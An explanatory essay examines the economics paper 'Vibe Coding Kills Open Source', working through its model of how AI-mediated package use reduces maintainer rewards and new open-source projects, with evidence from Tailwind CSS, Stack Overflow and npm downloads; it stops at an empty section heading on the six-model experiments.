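# Why AI package selection may make new open-source projects harder to launch

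## The paper and what it claims about new projects

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share under its licence. Much of it takes the form of packages, or libraries, which are reusable pieces of code that do a particular job, such as drawing a chart or reading a calendar date. Programmers publish packages in registries, which are public catalogues from which anyone can install a package with one command. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. A package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a program's total grows quickly. The Financial Times app relies on more than 2,000 packages, according to Learner's July 2026 article in the FT Weekend Magazine, *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*.

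All this code needs maintainers, people who keep it working as browsers, devices and other packages change. They fix faults, answer questions and review changes that outsiders propose, often alone and often unpaid. Learner's main example is Daniel Stenberg, who runs cURL, a tool that moves data across networks. Its maintainers estimate that its core library has more than 20 billion installations. Stenberg told Learner that he has long been the only person working on the project full time, and that he doesn't know exactly which volunteers will still be around tomorrow.

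Maintainers get different things in return. Some sell consulting, or a paid product that people discover while reading the manual of the free one. Others gain a reputation. A few months before he interviewed at the Financial Times, Learner released a free tool that shows the path water takes down a river, and he draws "a straight line" from that project to his job. Returns like these depend on a person noticing the project. Such people bring visits to the documentation, questions, bug reports, recognition, and occasionally paid work, which together are usually called engagement.

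### One task, done two ways

A programmer building a small online shop might need somewhere to store the orders. Working by hand, she searches a registry, finds a dozen packages that connect a program to a database, and compares when each was last released, whether its documentation covers her case, and how many other people use it. Developers often rely on signs of popularity, which Shen and Sood (2026) call social proof. However, when the two researchers bought "stars" (public marks of approval on the code-hosting site GitHub) for new Python packages, they found no discernible effect on downloads. The programmer chooses a package, reads its manual, gets stuck, and asks a question on the project's page, where she might also report a bug. Along the way she learns who the maintainer is and that he sells support contracts.

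A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code and can install packages itself. Lawfare says such agents find suitable open-source components as well as designing and testing the program. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks Anthropic's coding agent to "add a database". The agent installs packages, writes the code that loads them, configures the connection and saves the result into the project. The programmer didn't name a package, and she may not find out which one she has unless she opens the file that lists her dependencies. The package's maintainer gains a download but has no contact with the user.

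Her request leaves the agent to decide both which package the shop will use and who will deal with that package from then on. She could have picked the package herself and told the agent to install it. Much of the confusion about the paper that started this debate comes from treating these two decisions as one.

### Four economists and a model

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), a preprint dated 23 January 2026, argues that open source will shrink if people come to use packages through AI agents, unless maintainers find other ways to earn a return. Miklós Koren and Gábor Békés work at Central European University, and Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann are affiliated with Bielefeld University and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, later issued the work as Discussion Paper 21145, with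 the same abstract.

The paper's title borrows the term "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for a way of working in which the developer accepts every change unread and pastes error messages back without comment. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), Karpathy explicitly meant this for throwaway prototypes. Koren and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for any use of a package through an AI agent. An engineer who checks every line an agent writes is still vibe coding in their sense if she doesn't read the package's documentation or engage with its community. "AI-mediated use" is a plainer name for this, and "direct use" for its opposite.

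The paper is theoretical. Koren told Learner that the team began with standard models of international trade, in which firms compete with products of different quality, and then realised that this was "not a bad analogy" for open source. Not much money changes hands, he said, but every developer wants to be popular. In the model, a developer puts effort into building a project, finds out how good it is, and then decides whether publishing it is worth the trouble. Users choose among the published projects.

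Data play a minor part in the paper. Some figures set the model's parameters, such as the very uneven distribution of stars across GitHub projects. Others illustrate the problem, and the best known concern Tailwind CSS, a package for styling web pages. Masiero, in *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, repeats that Tailwind's downloads are higher than ever, yet traffic to its documentation has fallen by 40 percent since 2023 and revenue by almost 80 percent. The example shows that use of a package can grow while attention to it falls. But Tailwind was already famous and established, so its figures don't show whether an unknown package can find its first users.

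Learner credits the team with experiments on six coding models, in which packages that the models recommended often saw large increases in downloads without the engagement that usually keeps maintainers going. The experiments appear in neither the January text nor the CEPR abstract, so they look like a later addition. They bear on the January model's assumption that AI-mediated users give nothing back. They also suggest that an agent's recommendation is worth having, but the increase in downloads does not show whether agents prefer older packages to newer ones that are just as good.

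### Less attention, so fewer projects

The coverage of the paper contains three warnings for someone thinking of launching a package, but only one of them is a result of the model.

People who use a project through an AI agent do not read its documentation, ask questions or come across the paid product, so they give the maintainer less attention than direct users do. A developer who foresees this has less reason to start a project. Agents also make software cheaper to build, which encourages new projects, and the main result from Koren and colleagues weighs these two effects against each other. Under their assumptions, the loss of reward is much larger. With 70 percent of users working through agents, the cost of building a project falls by about 12 percent while the maintainer's reward per user falls by 70 percent, so fewer projects are built and fewer are published.

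Masiero, writing for the German technology site heise, reports this argument and neither of the other two, but the condition attached to it tends to be overlooked. Koren and colleagues derive the decline for a world in which maintainers earn their return only from direct users, as their abstract states. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* presented the decline as already under way, and faster than anyone predicted. A theoretical model can't establish either claim, but it can show that if rewards depend on direct use and agents replace that use, the incentive to start a project shrinks by more than easier coding can make up.

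To establish these conditions as facts, researchers would need to show that maintainers depend on what direct users bring, and not on salaries from employers who need the package or the satisfaction of solving a problem. They would also need to track individual packages and show that AI-mediated users bring less, as the Tailwind figures suggest for one package. Koren argued for this indirectly when he spoke to the press. He cited the claim by Anthropic's chief executive that Claude writes 70 to 90 percent of the company's code, inferred that programmers find it easy to switch to vibe coding, and concluded that human attention to open-source producers is shrinking. That is a reasonable guess, but the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how many programmers still read the documentation.

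The last piece of evidence, that developers respond by starting fewer projects, is the hardest to get. Counting new packages in a registry would not show this, because an agent can produce and upload a package in an afternoon, and many such packages could hide a drop in the number of projects that somebody means to maintain. The model similarly predicts that in the short run, while developers have agents but most users still deal with projects directly, developers will build more projects than before but publish a smaller fraction of them.

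In conversation with Learner, Koren asked why a developer who wants to be popular among humans would write something that only machines will use. That concern applies to people like Learner, whose river tool got him a job, but less to a company that publishes a package so that other firms will build on its product. Such a company may not mind whether a person or an agent installs the package.

### Koren's remark about the cold start

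Koren gave the most direct warning about new projects in an interview with the technology news site The Register, not in the model. PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper* quotes the interview. He said large projects would not disappear overnight and high-quality ones could still thrive, but promising new projects would have more trouble than before overcoming what he called the "cold start problem".

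A cold start problem is the difficulty of getting the first users for something people adopt because others already use it. A new package has no answered questions to help programmers who get stuck, no well-known companies listed as users on its front page, and no record of holding up over a few years of use. Its first users have to take it on trust, and their use then helps attract others.

Koren's remark can be read as giving either of two reasons why agents would make this worse. In the first reading, a new package gains users at the usual pace, but they arrive through agents, and the author receives no thanks, bug reports or job offers from them. The author concludes that the package has failed, or isn't worth more work, and stops. This is the attention argument applied to the months when a project is most fragile. In the second reading, the package doesn't gain the users at all, because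 the people who would once have come across it now ask an agent, and the agent installs something else.

The context favours the attention reading. In PC Gamer's report of the interview, Koren had been talking about lost recognition, reputation and job prospects, and he went straight on to maintainers of marginally successful projects who "may lose their motivation and stop contributing". His example was the "random person in Nebraska", from an xkcd comic in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on a small block that one such person has maintained without thanks since 2003. But that person's project has had users for more than twenty years. Giving up on an old project and failing to launch a new one are different problems, even if the same lack of attention could cause both. 404 Media linked the two by asking, under its headline, who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers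 of small projects give up.

Neither reading follows from the January model, because the model leaves out a project's early months. In the model, a project has all the users its quality earns as soon as it is published, without anyone having to hear about it first. Koren and colleagues do list the omission of most network effects (the ways a package gains from already having users) among their limitations, and they add that such effects could speed up the decline. So the cold-start remark is one author's informed extension of the paper, and it needs its own support. The natural test would compare new packages released before agents were common with those released after, matched as closely as possible for quality and purpose, and measure how long they take to reach a given number of independent users and how many never do. It would also need to track what developers heard from those users,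 to distinguish projects that died for lack of users from projects that had plenty but whose developers never knew.

### What agents pick

The remaining warning is about how libraries get chosen. According to Hackaday's summary of the paper, vibe coding replaces the "more organic selection process" with whatever was most common in the model's training data. The article later makes a stronger claim, that realistically only the most prevalent dependencies will get used. For a new project this is the most alarming of the three warnings, because a package released last month can hardly be common in data collected last year.

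In the January paper's model, the user selects the packages. Each user rates every published package by its quality and by a random factor for how well it suits that user's needs, and takes the best. The agent comes in afterwards and makes all packages more productive to use by the same proportion, which raises every rating but leaves their order unchanged. The abstract may give readers the idea that the agent does the selecting, because it describes an agent that builds software by "selecting and assembling" open-source packages.

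In the model, the programmer with the online shop has therefore picked her database package before the agent does anything. Two equally good database packages can expect the same number of users, even if one is ten years old and the other came out last week, and the same fraction of each package's users will work through agents. Age, download counts and training data play no part in the choice. Changing the model's numbers therefore cannot produce incumbent bias, which is an agent's tendency to choose an established package over an equally good new one.

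Koren and colleagues define AI-mediated use as use through an assistant trained on the package's documentation and code. This definition leaves out the difficulty new packages face. It fairly describes an assistant working with Tailwind, but it is false for a package that appeared after the assistant's training ended. The agent then has to search for the documentation and read it during the task, if it looks for the package at all.

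Holding the choice of package fixed helped the economists isolate what happens when attention disappears. They acknowledge that packages in the model differ only in quality, and they defend their treatment of the two ways of using a package by arguing that the method of importing it is unlikely to affect its use. They could not have learned much about choice from their data anyway. No direct estimate existed of how readily users swap one open-source package for another, so they took the figure from Clements and Ohashi's 2005 work on video games for consoles. Hackaday may still be right about agents, but it can't cite the paper as support.

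The two problems need different solutions. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, much as a music service pays artists. This would replace some of the reward that maintainers lose when people use their packages through AI, but it would not help a package that agents never install.

To show that agents favour established packages, a researcher would have to give them tasks that an established package and a new one would serve equally well, then record which they install. Ong and Vikati collected 2,430 tool picks from Claude Code. This is useful data, but it doesn't show bias by itself, because the tools picked most often may be better. The researcher would also need to know whether the agent could search the web, since an agent that can is less tied to its training data.

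A commenter on Hackaday's article agreed that an AI could steer programmers towards libraries that are prominent in its training data, but argued that someone searching by hand would end up favouring whatever is most prominent in Google. Programmers were never neutral judges of new packages, so agents make launching harder only to the extent that they favour incumbents more strongly than the programmers they replace.

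## How the model gets from lost attention to fewer projects

Koren and colleagues first calculate how many projects developers would build and publish if every user dealt with projects directly, as they did before AI. Then they add AI and calculate again. The model gives the number of projects under AI only as a fraction of the number before, so it can't forecast how many packages npm will hold in 2030.

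### How users choose among packages

Each published package has a quality, q, a single number for how useful it is to people in general, including its speed and reliability. The programmer with the online shop chooses the package with the highest value of q times the random factor for how well it suits her. Across many users, each package's share of users is proportional to q^σ.

The exponent σ (sigma) measures how readily users swap one package for another. When σ is higher, personal fit matters less, so fewer users stay with weaker packages that suit them and more choose the best ones. The paper uses a value of about 1.5, so a database package twice as good as its rival has about 2.8 times as many users (2^1.5).

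σ also determines how much users lose when packages disappear, because a programmer with fewer packages to choose from is less likely to find one that suits her. At 1.5, cutting the number of packages to 30 percent, with their average quality unchanged, cuts the value users get from them by 55 percent. That seems too much for packages that format dates, since dozens of them do nearly the same thing. It is easier to believe of databases, which differ in ways that matter to the programs built on them.

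Koren and colleagues took the 1.5 figure from research on video games. They expect packages to be harder to swap than games, which would make the true figure lower and the loss of packages more harmful.

### How developers decide what to build and publish

A developer incurs a development cost, Φ (phi), before she knows how good her project will be. Once she finishes the project, she learns its quality and decides whether to publish it. Publishing has a separate fixed cost, τ (tau), for packaging, documentation and later maintenance. This order of events is standard in trade models that follow Marc Melitz's 2003 work, where a firm learns how productive it is only after paying to enter a market.

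In the model, each project's quality is random and follows a Pareto distribution. The lowest possible quality is 1, and the chance that a project is better than some number x is x^−γ. With the paper's γ (gamma) of 3, one project in eight is better than 2 and one in a thousand is better than 10. This produces a few famous projects and many obscure ones, as on GitHub. The team measured how unevenly GitHub stars are spread and found an exponent of about 2, which in the model equals γ divided by σ. So γ is 3 only if σ is 1.5, and any error in the video-game figure for σ carries over into γ.

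Each user brings the developer a reward, π (pi), which combines reputation, career benefits and money. She publishes if π times her number of users is at least τ. The sharing cutoff is the lowest project quality at which she publishes. If her project falls below the cutoff, she keeps it to herself and recovers none of the development cost.

Developers keep starting projects until the average project only just pays for itself, a condition economists call free entry. If nobody profits on average, the reward from all users together must equal everything developers spend. With the paper's values, half of that reward goes on development and half on sharing. If the total number of users is set to 1, the formulas reduce to two lines:

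projects built = π / 2Φ

packages published = π / 2τ

The paper calls the first line entry. The second line doesn't contain the development cost, so cheaper coding can't change the number of published packages. If developers build more projects, those projects compete for the same users, the sharing cutoff rises, and the same number of packages clear it as before.

Every project in the model has one developer. cURL, with its single full-time maintainer, comes close, though Learner notes that its website lists more than 3,000 contributors. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out teams, and say larger teams would soften the decline only marginally. But contributors also improve the code, and in the model a project's quality never changes once it is finished. The model may therefore be too optimistic, because a project that loses its direct users loses reward but never gets worse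 for lack of their bug reports and fixes.

### Software as an ingredient of software

The development cost depends on the price of the developer's own labour, κ (kappa), and on how much she can get out of existing packages, U:

Φ = κ^(1−β) × U^(−β)

Here β (beta) is the weight of existing software in making new software, which the paper sets at one third. If U doubled, a new project would cost about 21 percent less. U rises with the quality and number of published packages. More projects therefore lead to better packages, which make the next projects cheaper and encourage more of them. Koren and colleagues call this "software-begets-software". The effect also works in reverse, so having fewer projects makes the next ones more expensive and discourages them.

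The one third comes from studies of how much firms' output responds to labour and to software. For information technology firms, estimates of the response to software and similar assets range from 0.03 to 0.36, so the paper's value is near the top. The team also tries two thirds, reasoning that about that much of a developer's effort goes into the stages where open source is most useful.

The model has too few projects even before AI arrives. Users get roughly 1,000 times as much value from packages as developers spend on making them, but developers decide whether to make a package based on their own reward, which is a small part of that value. Anything that lowers this reward makes the shortage worse.

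### What AI changes

Once the programmer has picked her database package, she decides whether to use it directly or through an agent. The model describes the agent by a single number, ζ (zeta), which is how productive AI-mediated use is compared with direct use. Users also differ in which way of working suits them, so they don't all switch at once. The share who use packages through an agent is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

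where θ (theta) measures how readily users switch between the two ways of working. With θ at 3, an agent half as productive as direct use attracts 11 percent of users, and one that is equally productive attracts half. The share reaches 70 percent when the agent is a third more productive and 90 percent when it is about twice as productive.

AI makes every package more useful because each user can choose whichever way of working is better for her. Usefulness rises by a factor of (1−v)^(−1/θ), or about 1.49 when v is 0.7. Developers use packages too, so this gain lowers their development costs, but only by about 12 percent because existing software has a weight of one third.

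The reward π changes much more. In the model, AI-mediated users bring the maintainer nothing, so π falls to (1−v) of its old level, or 30 percent at v = 0.7.

### While only developers use agents

In the paper's short-run case, developers build with AI but users still deal with projects directly, so the reward per user is unchanged. With developers' tools at the level corresponding to v = 0.7, the paper's formulas give 16 percent more projects built but the same number of packages published. The average quality of packages is 5 percent higher because a higher sharing cutoff excludes more of the weak projects, and users are 5 percent better off.

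*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before that developer was likely to be using AI privately. Developers who had adopted everything up to autonomous agents worked on 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. Both figures are larger than the model's, but a release can be a new version of an old package, and the estimates describe only developers who chose to adopt AI.

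The same researchers looked at four app marketplaces and found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. That fits the model, in which more projects must share a fixed pool of users.

The model's unchanged number of published packages fits the evidence less well. Socket's *AI has taken over open source* (2026) reports that AI tools are more than doubling the number of new npm packages per month, though it infers AI authorship from the number of em dashes in packages' descriptions. With the reward unchanged, the model could produce a doubling only if the sharing cost, τ, had halved. τ may well have fallen by more than half for someone who uploads a package and never looks at it again, since an agent can write the documentation and prepare the upload.

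But τ also includes maintenance, and there is evidence that AI can add to that work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) uses GitHub's 2025 introduction of an AI reviewer for proposed code changes as a natural experiment. Projects that adopted the reviewer initially received many more proposed changes, which gave their maintainers more to review. Human contributions later declined, but bot contributions stayed high and took longer to review. A single fixed τ can't represent both effects if packages become easier to publish but harder to maintain.

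*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) also reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI contributions hit large projects hardest, and that the maintainers of those projects now rank burnout as their top concern. In January, Stenberg announced that cURL would stop paying outsiders who found security flaws, citing an "explosion of AI slop reports" (quoted in Learner). A burden that grows with a project's popularity works more like a cut in the reward per user, π, than like a higher τ. In the model, that is worse for new projects, because cutting π by 10 percent lowers the number of projects built by about 12 percent, while raising τ by 10 percent lowers it by about 1 percent.

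(The paper's text states that a higher sharing cost increases the number of projects built. Its own formula gives a decrease, and the 1 percent figure follows the formula.)

### When users switch as well

In the long run users take up agents too, and the reward falls. With the paper's values, the number of projects built is multiplied by (1−v)^1.125 and the number of packages published by (1−v). The table gives results calculated from the paper's formulas, with pre-AI levels set to 100, β = 1/3, γ = 3, σ = 1.5 and θ = 3.

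| | Projects built | Packages published | Average quality | User welfare | Cost of building a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Short run, v = 0.7 for developers only | 116 | 100 | 105 | 105 | 86 |
| Long run, v = 0.5 | 46 | 50 | 97 | 77 | 109 |
| Long run, v = 0.7 | 26 | 30 | 95 | 64 | 116 |
| Long run, v = 0.9 | 7.5 | 10 | 91 | 42 | 133 |

User welfare here is the value users get from packages, including the help they get from AI. At v = 0.7, an AI agent makes each package 49 percent more useful, but user welfare is still more than a third lower because 70 percent of the packages are gone.

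At v = 0.7, AI cuts the cost of building a project by 12 percent before packages start to disappear. Once they have, a developer finds fewer good ones to build on and has to do more of the work herself, so her project costs 16 percent more than it did before AI, as the last column shows.

Average quality hardly falls because two effects nearly cancel. A lower reward raises the quality a project needs to be worth publishing, but having fewer competitors lowers it. The second effect is slightly stronger, so the cutoff drops by 5 percent and developers publish a somewhat larger fraction of what they build. A registry could therefore look healthy, judged by its average package, even while far fewer people were starting projects.

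Nobody has measured v, the 70 percent is an illustration, and none of this is a forecast for a particular year. Koren and colleagues cite estimates that the share of new Python functions written by AI rose from almost none to 29 percent within two years, and elsewhere describe the change as a rise to "majority usage". Neither is a measure of how many people use packages without dealing with the projects.

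### Why cheaper coding does not make up the loss

At v = 0.7, the lost reward alone would cut the number of projects to 22 percent of its old level. The direct saving from AI raises it to 26 percent.

Part of the reason is that some users gain little by switching. Suppose the programmer finds working through an agent about as good as working directly. If the agent improves a little, she switches and is barely better off, but the maintainer loses all the reward she used to bring. As agents improve, many users switch for what may be a small benefit, and maintainers lose the whole reward from each of them. Developers of new projects get only part of that benefit, since existing packages have a weight of one third in their costs.

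AI also has a narrow role in the model. It makes packages easier to use but doesn't change the price of the developer's own labour, κ, even though the most obvious thing a coding agent does is write code in the developer's place. Koren and colleagues defend this assumption with a survey in which experienced developers kept control of design and implementation when they used agents. The assumption was reasonable in 2025, but it is the one in the model most likely to become outdated.

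By the paper's formulas, the labour needed for a project would have to become about 84 percent cheaper to bring the number of projects at v = 0.7 back to its old level. Users would then be exactly as well off as before AI, with 30 percent as many published packages but about one and a half times the average quality. The number of published packages would not recover however cheap labour became.

On the evidence of May 2026, AI saves far less labour than the model requires. Demirer and colleagues found that developers with the full set of tools wrote 17 times as many lines of code, which would be more than enough, but they made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and only 1.3 times as many releases. The researchers attribute the smaller increases to the need for people to review the code and decide what to ship, and they estimate that AI is a poor substitute for this work. A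 new open-source project needs all of it. However, the effects of AI have grown with each generation of tools.

### How far the results depend on θ and σ

The paper's θ comes from trials in which AI assistance made programmers 26 to 56 percent more productive. Those gains, combined with the share of people who had adopted the tools, imply a θ of about 2.8, which the team rounds to 3, with 4 as an alternative. The trials took place in the early years of AI coding, when most research dealt with autocomplete and chatbots.

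The table applies the same formula to newer estimates, using the productivity gains that Demirer and colleagues measured. It assumes v = 0.7 and leaves the other values unchanged. The results are rough because the number of commits a developer makes is not the same as the usefulness of a package, but the paper's own method treats productivity gains in the same way.

| Measure of the gain from AI | Gain | Implied θ | Projects built (before AI = 100) | User welfare (before AI = 100) |
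|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 1.2 | 33 | 129 |
| Projects worked on | 50% | 3.0 | 26 | 64 |
| Releases | 30% | 4.6 | 24 | 54 |

The middle row happens to reproduce the paper's value almost exactly. But the first row violates the paper's assumption that users switch between direct and AI-mediated use more readily than between packages (θ greater than σ). If commits are the right measure, AI makes users better off even though the number of new projects falls by two thirds, because the remaining projects are so much easier to use.

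The fall in the number of projects is therefore a much more robust result than the harm to users. The model only works if θ is greater than 1, and even as θ approaches 1, the number of projects falls to 35 percent of its old level.

Koren and colleagues also recognise that adoption figures alone can't show whether agents spread quickly because people switch easily for a small benefit or because the benefit is large. Users lose much more in the first case.

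The number of projects and user welfare both fall further when σ is lower. If packages are harder to swap than video games and σ is 1, with γ reduced to 2 to keep the match with GitHub stars, then at v = 0.7 the number of projects falls to 22 percent of its old level and user welfare to 38 percent. Raising β to two thirds, with the other values as before, leaves the number of projects at 21 percent and welfare at 60 percent. With a larger β, AI saves developers more, but they also depend more on the packages that are disappearing.

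### Rewards that do not depend on direct use

The assumption that the whole reward comes from direct users matters more than any value of θ or σ. Chad Whitacre, who helps run two schemes for funding open source, objects to this assumption in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* (2026). He argues that the economists have mistaken open source for a business model, when it is a way for a community to develop software. In his view, Tailwind's troubles show the decline of one kind of business run alongside an open-source project. His counterexample is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built by vibe coding and which became the 14th most popular project on GitHub in about three months.

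OpenClaw is weaker evidence than it looks. The model assumes quality is spread so unevenly that an occasional enormous success is compatible with far fewer projects overall. OpenClaw's fans were also organising scores of meetups, and that kind of human attention counts as a reward in the model. Whitacre's general point is stronger, because although π includes reputation and careers as well as sales, the factor (1−v) shrinks them all at the same rate.

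Losing attention should affect people very differently depending on why they publish code. In the essay *The value of open source*, the developer Bleasel (2026) distinguishes people who are building a company or product, people who want to look like contributors, and people who enjoy making other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. The assumption that less attention leads to fewer projects fits the first two groups fairly well, since both need somebody to notice them. People in the last group may not care how a package reaches its users, and AI mainly makes their work quicker.

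Salaries are another exception. Learner reports that the cloud company Vercel has employed Rich Harris since 2021 and supports his work maintaining the web framework Svelte. His pay doesn't fall each time a programmer lets an agent read Svelte's manual, although Vercel might lose interest if people stopped talking about Svelte. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey which estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time.

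The model has no separate sector for companies that sell software to other companies, which the team lists as a limitation. Such companies can charge for access directly, so they may not need anyone to visit a documentation page. In Linux Foundation research that Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) links to, 72 percent of commercial open-source companies reported that AI's effect on them was positive on balance. However, a survey of existing companies can't count the founders who decided not to start one.

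Suppose half of the reward comes from sources that don't depend on how people use a package, and AI-mediated users still contribute nothing to the other half. Under the paper's formulas, the reward per user at v = 0.7 then falls to 65 percent of its old level instead of 30 percent. Developers build 68 percent as many projects as before and publish 65 percent as many packages. Users still end up 14 percent better off than they were before AI because the remaining packages are easier to use, so most would have no reason to notice the decline in new projects.

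## Whether use through agents brings a project attention

The model's steep decline depends on the assumption that people who use a package through an agent give its maintainer nothing. Koren and colleagues support this assumption with the case of Tailwind CSS and the collapse of Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Both were old and famous before AI affected them, and AI only partly explains what happened to each.

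### Tailwind's missing customers

Tailwind Labs gave its styling package away and sold ready-made page components and templates to people who liked it. In a January 2026 GitHub comment reproduced by Willison (2026), its founder, Adam Wathan, reported that traffic to the documentation was down about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80 percent. He wrote that "the docs are the only way people find out about our commercial products". He had just laid off three of his four engineers, and The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning* quotes him blaming "the brutal impact AI has had on our business".

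Wathan was slow to notice the decline. In an interview for Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, he said he kept thinking that revenue had stopped falling at a comfortable level, until he made a proper forecast and found that expenses would exceed revenue in about six months.

He says developers now ask an AI assistant for Tailwind code instead of opening the manual, so they never see the paid products. Koren and colleagues also show that Tailwind's weekly npm downloads rose while Stack Overflow questions about it fell. The drop in questions adds little evidence, because Stack Overflow questions about almost everything were falling.

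Lost traffic can't explain all of the lost revenue. At the old rate of buying, 40 percent fewer visits to the documentation would have cut revenue by about 40 percent. Revenue fell 80 percent, so each visit brought in only a third as much as before, though Wathan gave no starting date for the fall in revenue and the two periods may differ. Perhaps the people who stopped visiting were the most likely to buy. Or perhaps many people still saw the products but no longer wanted them, since an agent can write a passable menu or sign-up form in seconds. Such a drop in demand would also be an effect of AI, but a separate one from lost attention. It would hurt a newcomer who plans to sell convenient extras for a free package, but not one who hopes for a reputation or consulting work.

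Tailwind's pricing may also have contributed. According to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*, customers paid $299 once for lifetime access to the component library. A company that sells this way has to keep finding new buyers, and its revenue falls once most interested developers have bought, with or without AI. Wathan's appearance on Startups For the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* included a discussion of whether Tailwind should have charged a recurring fee.

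Wathan measures the fall in traffic from early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT and about two years before coding agents came into wide use. Search Engine Roundtable's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers After 40% Traffic Drop* (2026) treats the case as an example of AI search, in which a search engine answers the question itself and the reader never clicks through, as has happened to news publishers. The kind of AI responsible may not matter to a maintainer who needs visitors, but Tailwind's figures don't show how much of the loss is due to agents.

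On 8 January, within days of the layoffs, Anton Osika, who founded the AI website builder Lovable, announced that his company would sponsor Tailwind. Guillermo Rauch of Vercel made a commitment the same day. Other AI companies followed, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*. Later in the year, the e-commerce company Shopify bought the business. In *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, Wathan wrote that the package was installed more than 110 million times a week and promised that his team would keep maintaining it under the same free licence. Tailwind Labs stopped selling its paid products to new customers.

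Shopify rescued Tailwind, which it already relied on, but the business that had paid for the package did not survive. Wathan lists ChatGPT and X among the other products that use Tailwind, and his comment about the layoffs drew wide coverage. A developer whose six-month-old package is installed by agents but known to few people could publish the same comment and get no reply.

Few projects track their own numbers as closely as Tailwind did. After reading Wathan's comment, a member of the forum for Django, a Python framework for building websites, asked *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* They worried that a similar fall in traffic would weaken Django's pitch to sponsors, who pay partly to be seen. But as far as the writer knew, Django's website had no visitor statistics, so nobody could tell whether traffic had fallen.

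### Questions that nobody asks in public

The best causal evidence for the premise comes from a 2024 study of Stack Overflow by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Koren and colleagues cite. The researchers compared activity there with activity on similar forums whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Any general decline in programmers' questions should have affected all the forums, so the researchers could attribute the gap that opened after ChatGPT's release to ChatGPT. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25 percent lower than the comparison implied. The estimate depends on the assumption that the forums would otherwise have followed the same trend, and it covers only ChatGPT's first six months, when it could neither install a package nor run code.

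Since then, activity on the site has almost stopped. In the table below, the figures for 2008 and December 2025 come from *Can Open Source Survive AI?* (2026), and those for 2022 and June 2026 come from Learner. The peak and the latest count come from *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026).

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| First month, late 2008 | over 3,700 |
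| March 2014 (peak) | 207,000 |
| Just before ChatGPT, 2022 | over 100,000 |
| December 2025 | under 3,100 |
| June 2026 | under 1,500 |
| September 2026 | 986 |

The number of questions asked on the site each month had fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the only cause. But that decline took more than eight years. If the monthly count had kept falling by the same number each month, programmers would still have asked more than 50,000 questions in September 2026.

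Some of the later fall in questions may come from the site's own decline. Learner reports that the response rate, once around 80 percent, has halved. People who expect no answer have little reason to ask, whatever they think of chatbots. The 25 percent figure is therefore a safer measure of AI's effect than the 99 percent fall in questions since 2022 that Malo and colleagues report.

Stack Overflow helped packages indirectly. Most of its questions were about programming in general, and it never paid maintainers, but each answered question about a package became free documentation for the next user, and maintainers could read the questions to see where people got stuck. Programmers still get stuck on packages and ask for help, but maintainers can no longer read the questions. Johannes Wachs, who co-wrote a 2023 analysis of the site's decline, told Learner that people still produce this kind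 of data, "but that's private now", and that OpenAI and Anthropic learn a lot from their users.

A programmer who asks a chatbot about a package at least knows which package she is asking about. If an agent chooses the package, installs it and then fixes its own mistakes, she may not know which package it chose and may never need to ask about it.

### Why downloads are a poor count of users

Claims that use is rising while attention falls are usually based on download counts. Registries count requests for files, and most of those requests come from machines. Software teams typically have a server that rebuilds their program from scratch after every change to check that it still works, and each rebuild can download every package again. A team that makes fifty changes in a day may add fifty downloads to each package it uses. Mirrors, which are copies of a registry kept by other organisations,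 also download packages that no one has asked for. Downloads can also understate use, because a company that stores its own copy of a package may download it once for a thousand programmers.

*AI Won't Kill Open Source*, by the software company Petabridge, cites a count of 4.5 trillion requests to npm in a year, up 70 percent from the year before. Petabridge offers the number as evidence that AI is not replacing open-source packages. It is reasonable evidence of that, but it doesn't show that more people are using the packages.

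Packages are also installed without anyone choosing them, because other packages depend on them. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, shows how much downloads can exceed interest as a result. Anthropic's toolkit has about 3,300 stars on GitHub but 103.8 million downloads a month, largely because other packages depend on it. MetaGPT, a toolkit popular with researchers, has 67,500 stars and 42,000 downloads a month.

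Coding agents make download counts harder to interpret. Many agents do each task in a fresh, isolated copy of the project and reinstall its packages each time. A programmer who used to install a charting package once on her laptop may now cause several downloads a day without the package gaining a user. If downloads rise while engagement stays flat, it could mean that people who use the package through AI engage less than direct users do, but it could equally mean that the package has no additional users.

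A new package's download count is the easiest to distort because it starts so low. An author who sees 100 downloads cannot tell whether they came from interested people or a few machines. The number of other projects that depend on her package would be a better guide, although it leaves out companies' private projects. *ADK Arena* records both this number and downloads.

### The experiments with six coding models

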